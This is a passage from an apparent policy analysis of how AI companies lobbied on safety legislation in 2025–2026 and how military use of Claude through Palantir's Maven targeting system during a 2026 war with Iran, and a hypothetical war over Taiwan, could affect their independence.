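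OpenAI's position in September was partly similar. Lehane wanted states to keep passing safety laws until Congress acted, and expected Congress eventually to adopt their common standards. By then, neither company was publicly asking for the freeze the administration had wanted in 2025, even though one had a great deal of military work and the other had none.

Google's recent position is harder to establish. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a dispute over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Given its framework, Anthropic presumably supported the proposal. OpenAI says it favors independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation, so it may have objected to how often they would happen or how they would work. If Google opposed the proposal, it took much the same side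 as in 2024, when it still had its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms, and Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) gives further details. The draft was narrower than the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier.

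| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could stop a model | When it posed a catastrophic risk | Only if the government showed a court a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Risks covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development | The first three |
| Independent evaluators | Suggested that federal law might license them | Would register with the Commerce Department but need no license |
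| State laws | Override only narrowly | Override some; Anthropic later called the wording "not precise enough" |

The developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

Safety advocates were furious about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bill from Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argued that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, and that it could use up a rare chance to pass something stronger. Hashim thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

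An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" from the company's framework. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, gave a longer reply, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the draft with only a few of them. The draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development were too new to put into legal language. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

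Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, answered that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. The objection is strong because lawmakers who see a modest request from the industry's best-known supporter of regulation have little reason to demand more. Cimino's reply also explains only what the draft left out. It doesn't explain why the draft included a requirement to prove an imminent risk in court, which would limit what the government could do.

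Fear of losing military business probably doesn't explain the draft, because Anthropic no longer had any Pentagon business to lose. It had probably become more cautious about legislation for other reasons. Its dislike of such powers is older than its Pentagon contract, since it objected in 2024 to letting California act before a model did harm. It was also about to go public, and investors would worry if a government could keep its best model off the market.

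The government's treatment of Anthropic may also have influenced the draft. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March, and in June the government used export controls to take two of its models off the market. After that, Anthropic had good reason to want courts to check any official who can block its products, as does anyone who thinks a President might use such a power to punish critics. If this experience influenced the draft, the Pentagon's pressure did weaken what Anthropic asked for, by making it distrust the government that would enforce a strong law. The dependence argument does not cover this effect, which could outlast any contract.

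Anthropic may also have delayed a rival bill on advanced AI. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to introducing it when disagreements with the company put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. It is unclear whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

### Campaign money and private lobbying

Political spending is further evidence of what the companies want, because a donation costs more than a statement. According to Forlini, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave tens of millions of dollars to Leading the Future, which opposed state AI laws. Meta announced its own committees in August and September 2025, one for California and one for other states, and promised them tens of millions of dollars.

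On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the pro-regulation political effort that Carson co-founded. The gift was ten times what the Pentagon is publicly known to have committed to Anthropic under their 2025 agreement. Anthropic announced it on February 12, 2026, during negotiations with the Pentagon and two weeks before refusing the Pentagon's terms. It probably would have waited if it had been trying to avoid offending the administration.

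In early July 2025, the Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, so companies that disliked those laws had to fight them state by state, with midterm elections approaching. This is a simpler explanation than that month's Pentagon awards for why opponents of state regulation organized soon afterward. Meta spent heavily on the fight despite having no agreement with the Pentagon. Brockman also gave his own money, not OpenAI's, although his spending makes OpenAI's later enthusiasm for state laws harder to take at face value.

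Lobbying records are less informative than campaign donations. OpenAI and other technology companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, spent a total of $50 million on federal lobbying from January to September 2025, according to the campaign group Issue One, cited in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That total covers lobbying on everything from taxes to antitrust. Companies name the bills they lobbied on in federal disclosure forms but do not have to say which side they took.

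Much of the bargaining happens in private meetings. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in discussions before California passed a law on chatbots and children in September 2026. Forlini reported that Anthropic secured an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. The exemption may be sensible, but few people would have known that Anthropic had asked for it without press coverage of the talks.

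### Did military work change what the companies asked for?

None of the companies publicly followed the pattern that would most clearly support the dependence argument. In that pattern, a company would campaign for safety laws, win military work and then go quiet, while similar companies without such work kept campaigning. OpenAI became more willing to accept regulation after it entered classified networks. Anthropic endorsed a state safety law while it had a Pentagon contract and drafted its weakest proposal after losing the contract. Meta opposed strict state laws both before and after it allowed military use of Llama.

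Five companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and only Anthropic and perhaps xAI had given regulation much support that they could later withdraw. The 2024 election also changed the politics of AI regulation for every company. Bullock observed that after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the administration began to take AI's dangers to national security more seriously. OpenAI could therefore ask for national safety rules that autumn with less risk of angering its largest potential customer. Its support for state laws was riskier, so it is better evidence that military work had not stopped OpenAI from supporting regulation.

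Public positions also don't show what a company would have asked for without its military customers. OpenAI might have endorsed SB 53 in 2025, or Google might have supported a federal law, if they had not wanted government business. Positions taken before February 2026 also don't show how companies respond to the threat of exclusion, because the Pentagon had not yet used it against an AI supplier. The courts later found no proof that Anthropic's support for safety laws had caused its exclusion, but other companies could not have known that in the spring.

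The biggest limitation of this evidence may be that it concerns state laws on safety plans, in which the Pentagon has little stake. A law on autonomous weapons or military surveillance would restrict the Pentagon directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both spoken in favor of such limits. How hard each company lobbies for the restrictions in the Senate's defense bill would test its independence much better than its position on SB 53 does.

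## The 2026 war with Iran and what a war over Taiwan would change

In the spring of 2026, while AI companies argued over state safety laws, the US military was using one of their models to help choose bombing targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and made its deal with OpenAI. If the dependence argument is right, AI companies should become quieter and more compliant in wartime, and the war with Iran was the first chance to check this.

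### What the military used Claude for

Claude ran mainly inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines data from drones, satellites, radar and intercepted signals on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets. Language models let analysts ask questions in plain English, find patterns across thousands of these detections and work out possible courses of action. An officer can then compare the available weapons and order a strike from the same screen.

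The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS put at ten times what was possible before Maven. An intelligence official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. The official was anonymous and worked for an agency that helped run the program, so these speed estimates are rough at best. By April 8, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the scale and pace as new, since several militaries were already using AI in targeting.

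Officials have confirmed Maven's role more openly than Claude's. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, spoke on March 11 of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds. Accounts of what Claude did come from anonymous sources. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* cites the Washington Post's sources, who said that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them.

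Much less is known about Claude's role in the January 2026 raid that captured Maduro in Venezuela. The US military reportedly used Claude through a Palantir system, but reports do not identify the system or explain what Claude contributed.

Neither operation is known to have crossed either of Anthropic's two red lines. In Iran, officers were supposed to review every target. Two weeks before the war, a spokesperson said that neither red line related to current operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The war therefore showed how much the military valued Claude, but not whether it would respect a supplier's limit that interfered with an operation.

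Claude stayed in use during the six-month phase-out because no replacement was ready. Before the war, a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Pentagon staff and contractors thought it was better than the alternatives. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some were delaying the switch, while others planned to return to Claude once the Pentagon and Anthropic settled their dispute.

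### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American cruise missiles hit a girls' school next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Other death counts are higher.

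Press reports summarized in a July letter from 25 U.S. senators describe a record-keeping failure. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. Before the strike, people reportedly ignored warnings that the intelligence was old, for the sake of "expediency".

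The first accounts largely cleared AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who agreed. In October, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some of Cooper's staff had trusted its recommendations too much. These accounts are compatible. People failed to update the record, Maven turned the record into a recommendation, and other people accepted it. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. That may well be true, but it is little evidence of how carefully that person checked.

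No public evidence shows that Claude, rather than another part of Maven, recommended the school. Even if it did, Anthropic's safety staff could hardly have found the problem by testing Claude alone, because a model that reads an outdated record correctly will still recommend the wrong building. To catch such errors, testers would need access to the military's databases and to the officers who use the recommendations.

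The military also had few people left whose job was to prevent such mistakes. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection program by about 90 percent beforehand, but said nobody could know whether a larger team would have prevented the strike. According to Bloomberg, no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike.

### Questions from Congress

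Forty-six U.S. senators, all Democrats or independents who vote with them, asked Hegseth on March 11 whether the military had used AI to plan the Minab strike. They also asked for any procedure for checking AI-generated targets and gave him a week to reply. House Democrats led by Sara Jacobs asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it, Common Dreams reported.

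In another letter in April, a group of senators connected the loss of civilian-protection staff with the war, which had by then caused more than 1,700 confirmed civilian deaths. In a further letter on July 6, Warren asked how the Pentagon validates AI-generated targeting information and whether it uses AI in any military setting without human oversight. She also asked what safeguards its contracts with AI suppliers contain, noting that earlier requests had produced almost no details.

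The public has had almost no answers. Hegseth said in March that the investigation would take as long as necessary. Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, but Cooper said in May that the inquiry was still "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). When ProPublica asked about another letter from Democrats, a spokesperson said only that the Pentagon would reply to them directly. In mid-October, Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon had set no release date by October 23.

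Some replies may be classified. But senators in the minority can't compel an answer, so their questions put little pressure on the Pentagon and even less on its suppliers.

War also affected the courts. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion, it was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

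### What the companies said once fighting began

Anthropic kept both red lines after the war started and sued the Pentagon. But its tone softened in the first week, when Amodei apologized for the leaked memo and offered to keep supplying Claude so that troops would not lose an important tool during combat.

OpenAI tightened the surveillance clause of its contract on the third day of the war. The next day, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used OpenAI's models, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. In July, OpenAI published principles that loosened its public red line on autonomous weapons. This is the clearest wartime retreat by any company, but OpenAI's contract had been that permissive since the day before the war.

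The war may have made it harder for Google to refuse the classified agreement it signed two months into the fighting. But before the war began, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to remove their safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, and officials were confident that all three would accept the same standard for classified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

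OpenAI and Anthropic continued to speak publicly about safety law, and both backed the Illinois audit law that spring. Employees at OpenAI and Google also kept protesting after the fighting began.

The effect may have been small partly because the war hurt the companies so little. Anthropic's annual revenue was about $14 billion in February, according to Axios, and had grown almost sixfold by the end of October. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms just before a war that many in Congress opposed. In the first week of fighting, more than a million people signed up for Claude each day, Fortune reported.

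### What a war over Taiwan would change

A war with China over Taiwan would threaten AI companies' supply of chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, mainly on the island, and a blockade could stop exports within days. The companies could keep running the chips they had but would struggle to add more or replace those that failed. Data centers might also come under attack. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, noted that Iranian strikes had hit one in the United Arab Emirates.

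AI companies' civilian revenue would probably fall, because their customers would be in a deep recession. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about 10 percent of its annual output. AI companies' revenue could fall by a larger percentage if businesses cut spending on new software first, or by a smaller one if a shortage of computing power let the companies raise prices.

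Military demand would rise at the same time, and without new chips the military could get more computing power only by taking it from civilians. A company that gave the Pentagon a fifth of its capacity would have a fifth less to sell to everyone else, so military orders could cause part of the fall in civilian revenue.

Secrecy would probably increase too. In Minab, independent investigators found video of an American missile within days, and UN investigators later published a death toll. Much of a war over Taiwan would take place at sea, with few outside witnesses. If a model misclassified a merchant ship as a warship, the public and the company's own safety staff might never hear of it.

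Public opinion is harder to predict. Consumers rewarded Anthropic for a refusal during a war the United States had started. If China attacked first and killed thousands of American sailors, many of the same consumers might see a refusal as disloyal. But if the war became long and costly, they could later turn against the companies that supplied it.

Employees would face the same pull, and some who opposed work on Maven might volunteer to help defend Taiwan. Others might be unable to help, because many AI researchers in the United States come from China and could have trouble getting security clearances. Those researchers would then lose influence over military models, whatever they thought of the war.

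Published scenarios reveal little about how AI companies would behave in a war over Taiwan. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) played out a Chinese invasion 24 times, but it studied ships, aircraft and missiles. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), gives companies a larger part. Its leading American developer works ever more closely with the government, and officials discuss using the Defense Production Act to give the company its rivals' data centers. Chinese leaders consider moving against Taiwan, but no war over the island breaks out. The forecast is useful for imagining how a government might treat AI companies in an emergency, but is not evidence of what would happen.

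### How far the military share could rise

Suppose an AI company earns 98 from civilian customers and 2 from the military. War then cuts its civilian revenue by 40 percent, to 58.8, and multiplies its military revenue by ten, to 20. The military share rises from 2 percent to about 25 percent:

20 ÷ (20 + 58.8) = 25.4%

These numbers are invented, so it helps to see how the result changes with each of them.

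| Military revenue before the war (out of 100) | Growth in military revenue | Fall in civilian revenue | Military share during the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tenfold | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | Tenfold | None | 17% |
| 2 | Tenfold | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | Twofold | 40% | 6% |
| 2 | None | 40% | 3% |
| 0.2 | Tenfold | 40% | 3% |
| 0.2 | Hundredfold | 40% | 25% |

The starting share and the growth in military revenue matter most. The ratio of military to civilian revenue shows why:

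new ratio = old ratio × growth in military revenue ÷ remaining fraction of civilian revenue

Tenfold growth multiplies the ratio by 10, while a 40 percent fall in civilian revenue multiplies it by only 1.7, and a 70 percent fall by only 3.3.

A starting share of 2 percent is also high for OpenAI, whose Pentagon agreement allows for only about 0.2 percent. If its civilian sales fell 40 percent, OpenAI would need roughly $10 billion a year from the military to reach a 25 percent share. That is more than four times the $2.3 billion the Pentagon requested for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget, but only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's whole budget. A government fighting China could find the money if it thought the models were worth it.

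The share may still understate the pressure, because AI companies have large costs that they cannot quickly cut, such as long leases on computing capacity. In the first example, total revenue falls from 100 to 78.8. If the company's fixed costs are 75, it survives the war if it keeps its military customer and goes bankrupt if it loses that customer. In peacetime, losing the same customer would have cost it 2 in revenue. An executive in this position might drop a red line, or stop lobbying for a law that annoyed the President, even if no one threatened them.

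### How war could strengthen suppliers and their safety staff

The same shortage of chips could make the surviving AI companies harder to replace. New competitors could not train a frontier model without chips, and the military would need regular model updates to keep up with China. These companies could then ask for terms that the Pentagon would reject in peacetime.

The war with Iran gives only limited support to this idea. Claude was about as scarce as a model can be in February 2026, and a senior official admitted that its rivals were "just behind" for specialized government work. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic anyway and kept Claude during the phase-out. One official told Axios that the fight was also useful for setting the tone for talks with the other three companies. Michael has since said that the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model.

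Scarcity also gives the government more reason to compel AI companies to cooperate, as Hegseth had already threatened to do. But compulsion would work better for an existing model than for future ones, because officials can order a company to hand over a copy but can't easily make reluctant researchers build a good successor. Those researchers might therefore have some influence if they insisted on more testing.

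Failures in battle could help safety staff more directly. After the Minab strike, Cooper's command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Someone has to check that such a tool catches outdated records, and a company's testers could do some of that work. But the command's response to the failure was partly to use more AI, and the Pentagon has not published the investigation, from which outsiders could learn what to test for.

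In a war with China, commanders would have a selfish reason to demand reliable models. In the war games run by Cancian and colleagues, the United States used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. A model that mistook a decoy for a destroyer would waste a missile that nobody could replace for months, and Chinese forces would be trying hard to cause that mistake. Safety researchers already study how to deceive models, so the military would have a use for their skills. But it would value those skills for winning battles, and might still treat a model's refusal as a defect.

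The influence AI companies gained would depend on how long the war lasted. In the first weeks, commanders would probably waive tests to get models into use quickly, as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy already encouraged them to do in peacetime. In a war that lasted years, commanders would have time to learn which models had failed, and a supplier that could prove its model worked would have bargaining power.
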